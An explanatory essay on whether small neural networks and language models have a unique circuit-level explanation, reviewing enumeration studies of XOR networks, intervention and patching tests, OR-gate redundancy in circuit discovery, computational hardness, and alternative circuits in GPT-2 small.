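If learning more gates counts as a harder task, both the 2025 and 2026 studies found fewer circuits or interpretations for harder tasks. The two studies may not measure the same thing, though. The 2025 experiment also found fewer minimal mappings, a count that idle connections can't inflate. The redundant circuits in the 2026 abstract could be mostly one pathway with different idle parts attached. A simple task would then be easier to explain despite its higher count.

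### Training for longer

A network may have many explanations because its training stopped before it settled on one way of computing the gate. Méloux and colleagues tested this on XOR by varying the error at which training stops from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁶. They used networks of size k = 3, the standard size for the other single-gate tasks.

The circuit-first search found significantly fewer circuits, and fewer interpretations per circuit, at the loosest cutoff, 10⁻¹. Neither count varied significantly among the stricter cutoffs. In the algorithm-first search, the number of formulas with perfect mappings fell modestly but significantly at cutoffs of 10⁻⁵ and below, while the number of mappings per formula did not change significantly.

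The loosest cutoff, 10⁻¹, probably stands out because a network can meet it without learning the gate. One wrong output out of four adds at least 0.25/4 = 0.0625 to the mean squared error, so a network can still give a wrong answer with an error below 0.1, but not below 0.01. The lower counts at 10⁻¹ may come from networks that were computing a different function.

Among networks that had learned their gate, reducing the permitted error by a factor of up to 10,000 removed some formulas but still left far more than one explanation. Unfinished training therefore does not fully explain the ambiguity. Untrained networks that happened to compute a gate also had several explanations.

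Averages can stay stable even when individual networks change. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) tested every subset of hidden units in 30 recurrent networks that had learned running parity. The task is to track whether a sequence has contained an odd or even number of ones so far, which is equivalent to applying XOR at each step. All 30 networks were 100 percent accurate, but the smallest set of units that met the paper's threshold for carrying the parity contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

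The paper also reports that, in ten recurrent networks followed during training, the size of this smallest set could change while accuracy stayed the same. Stopping training at different times could therefore produce equally accurate networks with circuits of different sizes. Part of the change is due to the threshold, because a small shift in a unit's score can move a set from just below the threshold to just above it.

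### Noise in the inputs

Adding random noise to the inputs forces a network to give the right answer near the four Boolean inputs as well as exactly on them. This might remove some of the freedom that allows several explanations. Méloux and colleagues compared networks trained with and without Gaussian noise. The table gives averages per network:

| | Without noise | With noise | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
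| Perfect circuits | 52.3 | 28.6 | < 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | 2,270 | 16,400 | < 0.001 |
| Total interpretations | 107,000 | 285,000 | < 0.001 |
| Formulas with a perfect mapping | 2.70 | 2.56 | 0.766 |
| Minimal mappings per formula | 2.84 | 3.05 | 0.617 |
| Total minimal mappings | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.959 |

Noise almost halved the number of perfect circuits and hardly changed the number of mappings, but it multiplied the total number of interpretations by about 2.7. Whether noise seems to bring a network closer to a unique explanation therefore depends on whether one counts circuits or interpretations.

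One possible reason is that a network trained with noise relies on more of its connections. Fewer deletions would then leave its outputs intact, and the surviving circuits would be larger, with more neurons and connections to label. For the noisy networks, multiplying the average number of circuits by the average number of interpretations per circuit gives about 469,000, well above the average total of 285,000. The product can exceed the average total only if networks with fewer circuits tend to have more interpretations per circuit, which offers some support for this explanation. Circuit sizes would test it directly, but the comparison does not include them.

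The appendix XOR network, with 59 circuits, 114,230 interpretations and 12 mappings, is close to the table's averages without noise. The main-text XOR network has 159 mappings from only two formulas, about 16 times the average for a complete search, so it is unusually ambiguous by that measure.

The paper's main text describes the basic setup as using noisy inputs, but its appendix uses the same name for training without noise, so the size results could come from either. The 2.7-fold difference between the two is small beside the 24,000-fold growth in interpretations, and the mappings are almost the same either way.

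Noise can also affect how much the circuits differ from one another. The LessWrong series compared two leading perfect circuits within each of two XOR networks, one trained with noise and the other with almost none. According to *how far can observation take us*, both circuits from the noisy network followed the ideal boundary between outputs 0 and 1 fairly closely, while those from the other network behaved very differently from each other away from the four Boolean inputs. This is only suggestive, since there was one network of each type, but counting perfect circuits would not reveal the difference.

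### Uneven training data

In the standard experiments, a network sees all four inputs equally often. Méloux and colleagues also trained 100 networks on uneven mixtures. For each network, they drew four random numbers between 0 and 1 and divided each by their sum to get the frequencies p₁ to p₄ of the inputs. They measured the evenness of the mixture by its entropy,

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equally common inputs have an entropy of 2 bits. Frequencies of 85, 9, 4 and 2 percent have an entropy of about 0.8 bits, which was roughly the lowest value in the experiment. The researchers then fitted a straight line to each count. The slope is the estimated change for each additional bit of entropy:

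| | Slope per bit | Value of the line at 0 bits | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect circuits | −326 | 556 | 0.001 |
| Interpretations per circuit | +1,235 | 139 | 0.029 |
| Total interpretations | −174,000 | 367,000 | 0.018 |
| Formulas with a perfect mapping | −0.21 | 2.86 | 0.857 |
| Minimal mappings per formula | −0.14 | 1.42 | 0.807 |
| Total minimal mappings | −0.17 | 8.82 | 0.974 |

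When the data was more uneven, there were more circuits and more interpretations in total, but fewer interpretations per circuit. The algorithm-first results did not depend significantly on the data mixture.

The slopes are reliable only for the direction of each effect. At 2 bits, the fitted line predicts 556 − 2 × 326 = −96 circuits, which is impossible, and the measured average for even, noiseless training was 52.3. The true relationship must be curved, and a few networks trained on very uneven data, with several hundred circuits each, may account for much of the slope.

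Some of those networks may not have learned their gate. A wrong output adds at least 0.25 times the input's frequency to the error, so a network can get an input wrong and still meet the 0.001 error threshold for stopping training if that input makes up less than 0.4 percent of the data. With frequencies chosen this way, we should expect two or three such networks in 100. An XOR network that is wrong on one input computes a function that a single neuron can compute, which leaves more connections idle and allows a larger number of perfect circuits.

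### Training for sparsity

Several explanations remained after changes to the data, so a more direct approach is to push the weights towards a simpler arrangement. The study presented at ICLR 2026 tested two ways of doing this, L1 regularization and orthogonalization, but both correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit.

L1 regularization may have two opposing effects on the number of circuits. It can reduce the number by shutting down alternative pathways. But it also pushes weights to zero, and every connection with a weight of exactly zero becomes optional, which inflates the count as idle connections do for an easy gate. This inflation is avoided if the search deletes those connections first or counts only subset-minimal circuits.

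The number of neurons a network uses depends on the learning rule as well as on the task and the number of neurons available. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks trained with the reference rule used about 332 of the 2,048 neurons in the widest layer, while those trained with a rule that evens out the neurons' participation used about 2,046. Test accuracy was at least 96 percent with either rule at every width.

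## Stricter tests applied to the enumerated circuits

Changes in training left nearly every network with several explanations. The 2026 LessWrong series *Which Circuit is it?* instead keeps an XOR network as it is and gives its perfect circuits harder tests. It compares their outputs on unusual inputs, then changes the activations of individual neurons, then exchanges activations between two runs of the network.

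### The network and its numbered circuits

The series trains small MLPs on the same kinds of gates that Méloux and colleagues used. Its XOR network uses tanh neurons, whose outputs follow an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The output neuron gives a plain sum, called the logit. A positive logit counts as an output of 1, and a negative logit counts as 0.

*How far can observation take us*, the second entry, tests only the most complete perfect edge mask for each node mask, to keep the comparison simple. It refers to the leading circuits by their node mask numbers, mainly #34 and #44.

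The numbers don't fit the network described in the text, which has two neurons in each hidden layer. Four hidden neurons allow only 2⁴ = 16 node masks, so a simple list of masks would end before 34. The series also uses networks with three neurons per layer. These have 7 × 7 = 49 masks that keep at least one neuron in each hidden layer, enough for every number the series mentions. The text doesn't explain the numbering, so either the numbers follow some other rule or the tested network is wider than the text says.

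### Noise and unfamiliar inputs

Every perfect circuit is correct on the four Boolean inputs, so the second entry adds random noise to those inputs and measures how often each circuit's output bit still matches the full network's. All the circuits start to disagree with the network, but #34 and #44 do so to a similar degree. Which of the two is slightly closer to the network depends on the measure. Near (0,0), the logits of #44 seem to follow the network's more closely, but #34 matches the network's output bit more often.

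The next test uses inputs far outside the training range, such as (0,10) in place of (0,1). One input is still low and the other high, so the output should still be 1. Neither circuit is clearly better on these inputs.

Those results come from the network trained with noise (a standard deviation of 0.2). In the one trained with almost none (0.001), the tests separate the circuits more clearly, but the order depends on the test. Circuit #44 is more robust to noise than #47 but does worse outside the training range. We would have to decide which test matters more, and the network itself provides no basis for that decision.

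Some circuits in the second network outperform the full network on certain noisy inputs, which makes them worse descriptions of it.

The entry concludes that widening the range of inputs can't settle the matter in principle, because there is always a wider range. This is partly right. If two circuits respond differently to some input, a wide enough test will reveal the difference. But if each circuit matches the network in some regions and not in others, their ranking depends on which regions we test. If two circuits give the same output for every possible input, no test of outputs can distinguish them.

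### Changing individual neurons

The third entry, *Poking and editing the circuits* (2026), overwrites activations inside the network. It sets a neuron in the circuit to the same value in both the circuit and the full network, then checks whether their outputs change in the same way. It also changes neurons outside the circuit, which should have little effect on the network's output if the circuit explains the behaviour.

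The entry tries each kind of intervention with both normal values (close to those the neuron takes on the four Boolean inputs) and extreme values.

| | Normal values | Extreme values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurons inside the circuit | #34 follows the network slightly more closely than #44 | most circuits pass |
| Neurons outside the circuit | #34 and #44 both pass easily | every circuit fails |

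Circuit #34 has the higher average across the four conditions, but almost all of its lead comes from the condition with normal values inside the circuit, where the difference is small. The two circuits do about equally well in the other three.

We learn little about either circuit from the extreme values. For neurons inside the circuit, the likely reason is saturation. Setting a first-layer neuron to 1,000 pushes the second-layer neurons it feeds to −1 or 1, whatever the other neurons do. The network and the circuit then often produce the same constant output, even if they work differently.

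Setting neurons outside the circuit to large enough values almost guarantees failure. Suppose a circuit leaves out a second-layer neuron whose weight to the output is 0.01, and the rest of the output sum lies between −5 and 5. Setting that neuron to 1,000 adds 10 to the sum, so the network outputs 1 on all four inputs, which is wrong for XOR on two of them. In normal operation, the neuron can add or subtract at most 0.01, because a tanh activation stays between −1 and 1.

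The failures show that the circuits can't predict what the network does in these artificial states. The entry takes them as a sign that the rest of the network influences the circuit, but they are weak evidence that the excluded neurons matter in ordinary use, since normal values outside the circuit had little effect.

### Exchanging activations between two runs

*Comparing across possible worlds*, the fourth entry, treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else in the network as its environment. It runs the network on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one, then copies activations from one run into the other. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run is called denoising, and the reverse is called noising. We can do either to the circuit or to its environment, which gives four scores:

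| Score | Run the network on | Overwrite | With activations from | The circuit passes if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sufficiency | corrupted input | the circuit | clean input | the clean output returns |
| Necessity | clean input | the circuit | corrupted input | the clean output disappears |
| Completeness | corrupted input | the environment | clean input | the clean output does not return |
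| Independence | clean input | the environment | corrupted input | the clean output remains |

The inputs should have different outputs. Otherwise, we can't tell whether the clean output has returned or was there all along.

Several node masks have perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only #34 has the highest score for completeness. It also has the highest score for independence, and the entry calls it the clear winner among the node masks.

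The ties on sufficiency and necessity may come from the network's shape. In such experiments, neurons that we don't overwrite usually recompute their activations from their current inputs. If they do so here, any circuit that contains a whole hidden layer passes both tests automatically. When a circuit contains the whole second hidden layer, the output neuron receives values only from the circuit, so copying the circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run must restore the clean output. The same is true when it contains the whole first hidden layer, because any second-layer neurons outside the circuit recompute their clean activations from that layer. Likewise, copying the circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run must produce the corrupted output, so the circuit also passes the test for necessity.

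In a network with two neurons per hidden layer, every circuit that can compute XOR contains at least one whole hidden layer. Any other circuit is a chain with one neuron in each layer, and its output can move in only one direction as the first neuron's weighted sum rises, so it can't compute XOR. If the tested network has the width given in the text, none of its perfect circuits could have failed either test.

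Completeness and independence are harder tests to pass. If we overwrite an excluded first-layer neuron with its corrupted activation, the circuit's second-layer neurons recompute their activations using that corrupted value. The circuit must still produce the clean output despite this. Without recomputation, sufficiency and independence would be the same test, since both would combine clean activations in the circuit with corrupted ones everywhere else. The two scores differ, which suggests that the neurons did recompute.

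The full network would score perfectly on all four tests, because there is nothing outside it to overwrite. Larger circuits therefore tend to score higher, and we need a separate rule about size to avoid selecting the full network. When two circuits differ in size, the difference in their scores may partly reflect how much of the network each one keeps.

The selection of #34 also relies on only one trained network. It would be more convincing if the same tests picked out a single node mask in many networks with different starting weights. We also have no independent way to check that #34 is correct, because we know the truth table the network learned but not which of its circuits should count as the right answer.

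The fourth entry also warns that its results depend on a particular theory of causation. One problem it raises is that each neuron is a deterministic function of the layer below, which breaks the usual rules for inferring causal graphs from patterns of independence in data. This is a smaller problem here than in most sciences because we already know the network's graph and can find the effect of an intervention by carrying it out.

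### Ties between edge masks

After choosing #34, the fourth entry returns to the edge masks it had set aside. All the leading edge variants of #34 have the same four scores, and in some pairs neither variant contains the other. The entry suggests that methods based on activations may have reached their limit, and proposes studying the network's parameters, such as its weights, instead.

The tie may have a simpler cause. The result of overwriting neurons in the full network depends on which neurons we overwrite, not on which connections a circuit keeps between them. Two circuits with the same node mask therefore necessarily get the same scores, and we can't infer from the tie whether their connections have the same effect.

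We can also use activations to test connections. For example, suppose neuron h feeds both g₁ and g₂, and one edge variant leaves out the connection from h to g₂. We run the network on a clean input and give g₁ h's clean activation, but give g₂ the activation that h has on a corrupted input. If the output changes, the omitted connection matters. To test the whole variant, we corrupt all the connections it leaves out at once.

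This test would still leave ties between variants that differ only in idle connections, which a preference for the smaller circuit could often break.

### Two pathways that each suffice

The series doesn't know the right answer for its trained network. An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network so simple that we can see everything it does. The input X is a single bit. Two neurons, A and B, copy it, and the output is

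Y = A OR B

The network therefore computes Y = X through two pathways, and either would be enough. The four candidate circuits are ∅ (neither neuron), {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To run a circuit, we set every neuron outside it to 0.

If we test only the output, ∅ is wrong whenever X = 1, while the other three circuits are always right. Choosing the smallest perfect circuit removes {A, B} but leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged and turns {A} into {B}, so no rule that treats the two neurons alike can break this tie.

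The appendix then adds interventions that set A or B to a fixed value. A circuit has to predict what the full network will do. It ignores an intervention on a neuron that it doesn't contain, because that neuron stays at 0. The table shows how often each circuit is wrong if X is equally likely to be 0 or 1:

| Intervention | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
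| Set A to 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Set B to 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Set B to 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

If we set A to 1, the network outputs 1 for both values of X. Circuit {B} still outputs X, so it is wrong when X = 0. By symmetry, {A} is wrong when we set B to 1 and X = 0. Only {A, B} matches the network in every case, so it is the unique best explanation.

Setting A to 1 is the same as copying its activation from a run with X = 1, so it is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy can therefore distinguish these candidates even though their outputs don't.

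The patching scores agree. With X = 1 as the clean input and X = 0 as the corrupted one, {A} passes the tests for sufficiency and independence but fails those for necessity and completeness. Swapping the two inputs reverses all four results. Circuit {A, B} passes all four tests in both directions.

The richer test, combined with minimality, can restore uniqueness without giving up on simplification. This isn't visible when {A, B} is the whole hidden layer, but we can add a third neuron, D, with no influence on the output. Both {A, B} and {A, B, D} then pass the richer test, and choosing the smaller circuit gives {A, B}. We need interventions to keep the second pathway in the explanation and minimality to leave out the idle neuron.

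Changing one neuron at a time is not always enough to single out one circuit. One example is a network with four neurons, A to D, that all copy X, and an output that is 1 when at least two of them are 1. The circuit {A, B, C} gives the right output for both values of X. It also predicts the effect of every intervention on a single neuron, because changing one copy never changes the output of either the circuit or the network. By symmetry, the other three circuits with three neurons also pass, and no smaller circuit does, so four circuits tie for smallest.

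Circuit {A, B, C} no longer matches the network when we change two neurons together. If X = 0 and we set A and D to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit leaves out D, so it has only one active neuron and outputs 0. In a tiny network we can try every pair or larger group of neurons, so we don't have to know in advance which interventions will reveal a missing pathway.

The appendix also gives a general rule for cases where at least one candidate is exactly right on every question. Adding questions can then only shrink the set of perfect candidates or leave it unchanged, so removing questions can't make an explanation unique if the broader test leaves a tie.

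The condition that some candidate answers everything exactly does not always hold. When the LessWrong series used extreme values outside the circuits, every circuit failed. If we exclude the full network, a stricter test can therefore leave no acceptable circuits where there were several before. We then have to accept approximate answers or drop some of the questions, and which circuit does best may depend on that choice.

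When several explanations pass a test equally well, the paper recommends reporting all of them. If we have tested only the output of the two-pathway network, we should report that either pathway suffices instead of presenting {A} as the circuit.

### Why searches find part of an OR gate

Redundant pathways also cause trouble for the methods that find circuits in language models. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace much of the problem to a type of connection they call an OR gate. They classify the connections into a component by what happens when we ablate them:

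- In an AND gate, removing any one connection nearly eliminates the component's effect on the output.
- In an OR gate, the effect remains as long as at least one connection remains.
- In an ADDER gate, each connection contributes part of the effect, so removing one weakens it.

Most discovery methods use noising. They start from a normal run, corrupt one connection at a time and keep those whose corruption changes the output. This finds every connection in an AND or ADDER gate. In an OR gate with two connections, corrupting the first has no effect, so a greedy search removes it. Corrupting the second then changes the output, so the search keeps it. The resulting circuit contains only one of the two connections, and which one depends on the search order.

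Methods that learn a mask by gradual adjustment also find only part of the gate, and which part they find depends on the mask's initial values. Methods that estimate each connection's importance from gradients can miss both connections, because each looks unimportant while the other is intact.

This can produce a large number of equally small circuits. Chen and Zhu's group prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs only one connection from each OR gate. If a network had ten separate OR gates with two connections each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, all with the same size and output. Each would leave out ten backup connections.

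Denoising has the opposite weakness. It starts from a corrupted run and restores one connection at a time, so it can miss part of an AND gate, where restoring one connection does nothing while the other is still corrupted. It finds both connections of an OR gate because restoring either one is enough to change the output.

Chen and colleagues therefore combine noising and denoising. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. They tested the combination on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, with three discovery methods and three tasks, including indirect object identification. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model's performance more than removing circuits of the same size found by noising alone, which suggests that the combined circuits included more of the backup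 pathways.

The results also varied less between runs. The researchers extracted 30 circuits with different random seeds and counted the connections on which each pair differed. For circuits of 5,000 connections on indirect object identification, combining the methods reduced the average difference by about 127 connections for a greedy search, 15 for a gradient method and 510 for a learned mask. So part of the variation came from the choice of intervention, though these reductions don't show how much variation remained.

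The labels AND and OR depend on which input we call clean. In the two-pathway network, suppose the clean input is X = 1 and the corrupted one is X = 0. Corrupting A alone leaves the output at 1, so A and B form an OR gate. If the clean input is X = 0, corrupting either neuron changes the output from 0 to 1, so the same two neurons form an AND gate. Denoising is noising with the two inputs exchanged, so if a search of a Boolean network uses every pair of inputs in both orders, it includes both kinds of test.

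Three types of gate may not be enough to describe the networks in the enumerations. For example, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing noising with denoising can't identify an XOR gate. Corrupting one of its two inputs changes the output, but corrupting both changes it back. To detect an XOR gate, we have to corrupt its inputs together as well as separately.

### What the stricter tests leave undecided

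Interventions are best at exposing circuits that reproduce the output but leave out a working backup. If they only distinguish between node masks, they can't be expected to reduce the 85 perfect circuits in the main-text network of Méloux and colleagues to one. That network has two hidden layers of three neurons each, so 49 node masks keep at least one neuron in each hidden layer. Nine of these keep exactly one neuron in each layer and can't compute XOR. The 85 circuits therefore share at most 40 masks, an average of more than two circuits per mask. Even a perfect method for choosing the mask could leave several circuits, and narrowing them further would require tests of individual connections.

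Choosing one circuit also leaves open what its neurons compute, which the LessWrong series doesn't test. Some of the series' methods could help, since overwriting neurons is also the way to distinguish between interpretations such as the first two for circuit 8 in the appendix network.

No intervention can distinguish pairs such as formulas 1 and 2, which differ only in the names of the two values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes ambiguity that calls for more interventions from ambiguity that calls for a narrower class of permitted explanations. Missing pathways cause the first kind, and relabelled gates cause the second.

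## What happens beyond networks that can be searched completely

The complete counts of circuits and interpretations come from networks with at most ten hidden neurons. GPT-2 small, a common test model for circuit methods, has about 32,500 connections between its components. In a model of this size, researchers can search a small part completely, look for a few alternative circuits in the whole model, or prove something about one circuit without listing the others.

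### Why complete search stops

Faster computers barely increase the size of network that can be searched completely. A better algorithm might find the smallest circuit without trying every subset of connections, but Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham proved in an ICLR 2025 paper that this problem, like many other circuit-finding problems on MLPs, is intractable. Unless P = NP, which few computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the network.

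A small example shows where the difficulty comes from. A network has five hidden neurons, and its output neuron fires if at least one of them does. There are seven test inputs, and no hidden neuron fires on the seventh.

| Hidden neuron | Fires on inputs |
| --- | --- |
| h₁ | 1, 2, 3 |
| h₂ | 4, 5, 6 |
| h₃ | 1, 4 |
| h₄ | 2, 5 |
| h₅ | 3, 6 |

A circuit is perfect if the neurons it keeps together cover inputs 1 to 6. Finding the perfect circuit with the fewest neurons is therefore a set cover problem, a classic hard problem. Any set cover problem can be turned into a network of this kind, so an algorithm that quickly found the smallest perfect circuit in every network would also solve every set cover problem quickly.

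Deleting one neuron at a time is fast but unreliable. If we start by deleting h₁ and h₂, we end with {h₃, h₄, h₅}. If we start with h₃, we end with {h₁, h₂}. The two circuits share no neurons, and neither can lose another, but only the second is the smallest.

A worst-case result like this concerns the hardest networks of each size. Trained networks may be much easier to search, just as existing programs solve many large set cover problems that come up in practice. The result also doesn't establish how many circuits a network has, since a search can be hard with one solution or easy with thousands. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the hardness of these problems may leave explanations underdetermined, but underdetermination depends on how many explanations would remain with unlimited computation, not on how hard they are to find.

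### Circuits that come with a proof

Some guarantees need far fewer tests than a complete search. The four grades of minimality in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* differ enormously in this respect. For a network with 1,000 removable components, the number of circuits we might have to test is:

| Grade | What it guarantees | Tests needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quasi-minimal | at least one component is indispensable | about 10 |
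| Locally minimal | no single component can go | at most 500,500 |
| Subset-minimal | no smaller circuit inside it works | up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |
| Cardinally minimal | no circuit anywhere has fewer components | up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ |

The first grade takes only about ten tests, which are enough to find an indispensable component. We put the components in any order and keep only the first i. Keeping none fails and keeping all 1,000 works, so at some point adding one component turns a failing circuit into a working one. We find such a point by repeatedly halving the range of i. For local minimality, we try deleting each remaining component and start again after every success, which takes at most 1,000 + 999 + … + 1 tests.

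Finding a subset-minimal circuit sometimes takes no more computation than finding a locally minimal one. If adding components never breaks a working circuit, as in the five-neuron network above, every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal. If a locally minimal circuit contained a smaller working one, adding all but one of the missing components back to the smaller circuit would leave it working, which contradicts local minimality. This argument fails in networks where components cancel each other out.

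Each test also has to cover the inputs. Four Boolean inputs can be tried one by one, but nobody can try every possible image. Provable methods use a verifier, a program that proves statements about every input in a continuous region. The statement to prove about a circuit C and a network N has the form

|C(x) − N(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region

where δ is the permitted difference. Such a proof rules out a failure on some untested input within the region, which testing a sample of inputs can't do.

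A proof that a circuit is minimal does not rule out other minimal circuits. In the five-neuron network, {h₁, h₂} and {h₃, h₄, h₅} would both be subset-minimal. Only {h₁, h₂} would be minimal under the cardinal grade, but in the network with two interchangeable pathways, the pathways tie even under that grade. The guarantee covers one circuit and sometimes its subsets or smaller circuits. Uniqueness would also require a proof that no other circuit of the same grade exists.

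### A digit classifier cut in two

Méloux and colleagues tried to extend their result to a larger network by searching only its last part. They trained an MLP with layer sizes (784, 128, 128, 3, 3, 3, 1) to distinguish MNIST images of handwritten zeros and ones, and cut it at the first layer with three neurons. The first part, (784, 128, 128, 3), turns an image into three numbers, and the second part, (3, 3, 3, 1), turns those numbers into an answer.

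The second part has only 21 connections, so it can be searched completely. The researchers ran the training images through the first part, used the outputs as test inputs for the second, and found 3,209 valid circuits there.

They infer that the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209. If the first part contains no valid circuit, neither does the whole network. If it does contain one, each of the 3,209 circuits can continue it.

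The two parts are N₁ and N₂, and the circuits inside them are C₁ and C₂. The search established that C₂(N₁(x)) = N₂(N₁(x)) for every training image x. The conclusion requires C₂(C₁(x)) = N₂(N₁(x)), which follows if C₁ produces exactly the same three numbers as N₁. But deleting connections usually changes those numbers, and the equality may then hold for some choices of C₂ and fail for others.

For example, suppose the second part uses only two of the numbers, m₁ and m₂, and outputs 1 when their sum is above 0.5:

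| | m₁, m₂ for a one | m₁, m₂ for a zero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full first part | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1, 0.1 |
| Sparse circuit in the first part | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.1, 0.3 |

With the full first part, the second part still works if it keeps only m₁ or only m₂, so it has at least two valid circuits besides the full version. The sparse circuit in the first part works with the full second part, since its sums are 1.2 and 0.4. It also works with m₁ alone, but with m₂ alone the output is always 0. Whether a circuit in the first part works can therefore depend on which circuit is used in the second part.

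The example is also a counterexample to the first branch, because the combined circuit classifies both digits correctly even though the sparse circuit doesn't reproduce the three numbers. So the whole network could have valid circuits even if no circuit in the first part reproduces that part's output.

The whole first part is itself a circuit that always satisfies the condition. The paper's definition of a circuit allows this, so the full network has at least 3,209 valid circuits on the training images. But they all share the 117,120 connections of the first part and can differ only in the other 21. None of them would pass the sparsity cutoff of 0.3 that the researchers used in their size experiments. To get 3,209 sparse circuits, we would need a sparse C₁ that works with every continuation, and the researchers didn't look for one.

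The result shows that ambiguity can arise with images as well as with Boolean inputs. But the first part may already separate the two digits. The second part would then only have to pass on the answer, and idle connections could inflate the count.

### All 4,096 subsets of twelve neurons

Claims about language models often concern a small group of neurons, and researchers can test every subset of a small group. In a 2026 essay, the company Goodfire reported that removing 18 neurons from a language model with 32 billion parameters changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers had little effect. The experiment showed that the group mattered, but not whether all 18 neurons were necessary or whether removing a different group would have had the same effect.

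In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) studied these questions in three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The main experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" To answer this, a model has to get from the film to Simba and then from Simba to Scar.

For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons. Six had the strongest measured individual effects, and the other six were the next strongest by a gradient-based estimate. Yavuz then copied their activations from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question, but only at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers.

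The model's margin is its score for "Scar" minus its score for "Simba". A set of neurons flips the answer if copying its activations makes the margin negative. Twelve neurons have 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured all of them for every question.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by all 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
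| Flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flipped by each of two subsets with no neuron in common | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Smallest flipping subset for the *Lion King* question | 4 neurons | 8 neurons | 7 neurons |

So the full group was rarely necessary. It flipped the answer in 28 cases, and in 17 of those, two separate parts of it could each flip the answer alone. These subsets change the network's output, so they aren't alternative circuits in the sense of the XOR enumerations, where a perfect circuit reproduces the output.

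Simple addition may explain much of the pattern. Adding up the effects of single neurons and rescaling the total predicted the subsets' effects well, with typical R² values of 0.84 to 0.90. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1. If the margin is 3.5, any four neurons flip the answer, so the 12 neurons can be split into three separate groups that each flip it. If the margin is 6.5, a flip takes seven neurons, and any two groups of seven out of 12 must overlap. The size of the margin alone can therefore determine whether separate subsets flip the answer, even when the neurons work in the same way.

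The results fit this account. Separate subsets existed in 13 of the 15 cases with a margin below 4, but in only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. Yavuz calls the comparison exploratory, having chosen the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

The controls also show that such experiments can easily mislead. Copying the selected neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question reduced the margin by roughly 85 to 92 percent, so part of the effect is general disruption. In a separate experiment on capital cities, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin by 27 percent, while doing the same to random neurons barely changed it. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with values from other capital questions had almost no effect. These neurons were nearly constant across questions, much like a bias, so they probably carried little information about any particular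 capital. Comparing them only with random neurons would not have revealed this.

The study is a single-author preprint with at most 11 questions per model and one random group per question. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by their scores and didn't check them by letting the model write out its answer. The four subsets that Yavuz checked this way for the *Lion King* question all contained the same two neurons. The search was complete only within the 12 neurons, selected mainly for their individual effects, so we can't use it to determine how many other groups in the model would flip the answer.

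### Searching for circuits that share few connections

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for alternative circuits throughout GPT-2 small. The paper calls a circuit a "sheaf" if it still performs the task when everything outside it is set to zero. This is close to how Méloux and colleagues test circuits. A sheaf's components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers.

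The search gives every connection an adjustable score and changes the scores gradually to minimise

loss = fidelity + λ₁ · sparsity + λ₂ · completeness + λ₃ · overlap

The first three terms penalise wrong answers, unnecessary connections, and circuits whose removal leaves the rest of the model able to do the task. The overlap term penalises connections that earlier searches used, which pushes each new search away from the circuits already found.

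On indirect object identification, the researchers found two circuits that were both 100 percent accurate. One had 1,158 connections and the other had 1,289. They shared 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, an overlap of 4.1 percent.

The paper describes this overlap as close to what chance would produce. But two random selections of these sizes from about 32,500 connections would share about 1,158 × 1,289 / 32,500 ≈ 46, and the circuits share about twice as many. If we compare components instead of connections, the overlap is 64.2 percent, so the circuits use many of the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently.

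Without the overlap term, two searches with different random seeds found circuits that overlapped by 18.5 percent. A researcher who ran an ordinary search a few times might therefore conclude that the circuits have much in common and miss alternatives that overlap less.

Twenty searches with the overlap term found circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6 percent. Together they used 7,382 connections, and only 11 appeared in all of them. The paper treats the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core. But each circuit contained only about 3 percent of the connections. Twenty random selections of that size would almost certainly share none, so the 11 shared connections need an explanation.

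These 11 connections reached over 90 percent accuracy on their own, and three of them, forming a single path from input to output, reached 86.7 percent. The experiments on this path support both sides:

- Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or more.
- Removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.
- A search that could not use any of the three failed to find a circuit with more than 80 percent accuracy on the whole task.
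- When the researchers divided the task by the order in which the names appear, such a search found accurate circuits for each half.

Someone defending a common core could cite the second and third results, while the paper uses the first and fourth to argue that no connection is indispensable. Whether the path is essential therefore depends partly on whether the two word orders count as one task.

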